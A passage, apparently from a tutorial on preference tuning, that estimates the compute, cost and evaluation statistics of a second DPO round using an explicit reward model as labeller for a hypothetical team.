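The team also trains an explicit reward model on the same pairs and tests both rewards on its 400 labels. Suppose the explicit model is right 66% of the time and DPO's implicit reward 57%. The explicit model is then worth trying as a labeller. The DPO policy writes eight responses to each of the 20,000 prompts, the reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the team runs another round of DPO on these new pairs. At 400 tokens per response, the policy generates 64 million tokens. Ettinger and colleagues reached about 2,900 tokens per second on eight A100 GPUs with much longer responses. At that speed, the job would take about six hours.

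If the explicit model is right only 53% of the time, a second round would mostly amplify its mistakes. The team could test an existing reward model or a strong language model as the judge on the same 400 pairs. If neither works, the money is better spent on new human labels for the policy's own responses than on more training.

Full RL with PPO or GRPO makes little sense as a first step here. It would cost more and exploit errors in the same reward model, and the team has only 400 labels to detect this. RL would make more sense if some of the prompts turned out to have checkable answers.

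For the final test, the team compares the two DPO models on the 500 reserved prompts. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so a 56% win rate for the second round would be convincing, but 52% would not. If the reward model and the second round take 20 GPU-hours each, the whole project takes about 170 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that is $340, probably less than the hand labelling would cost.
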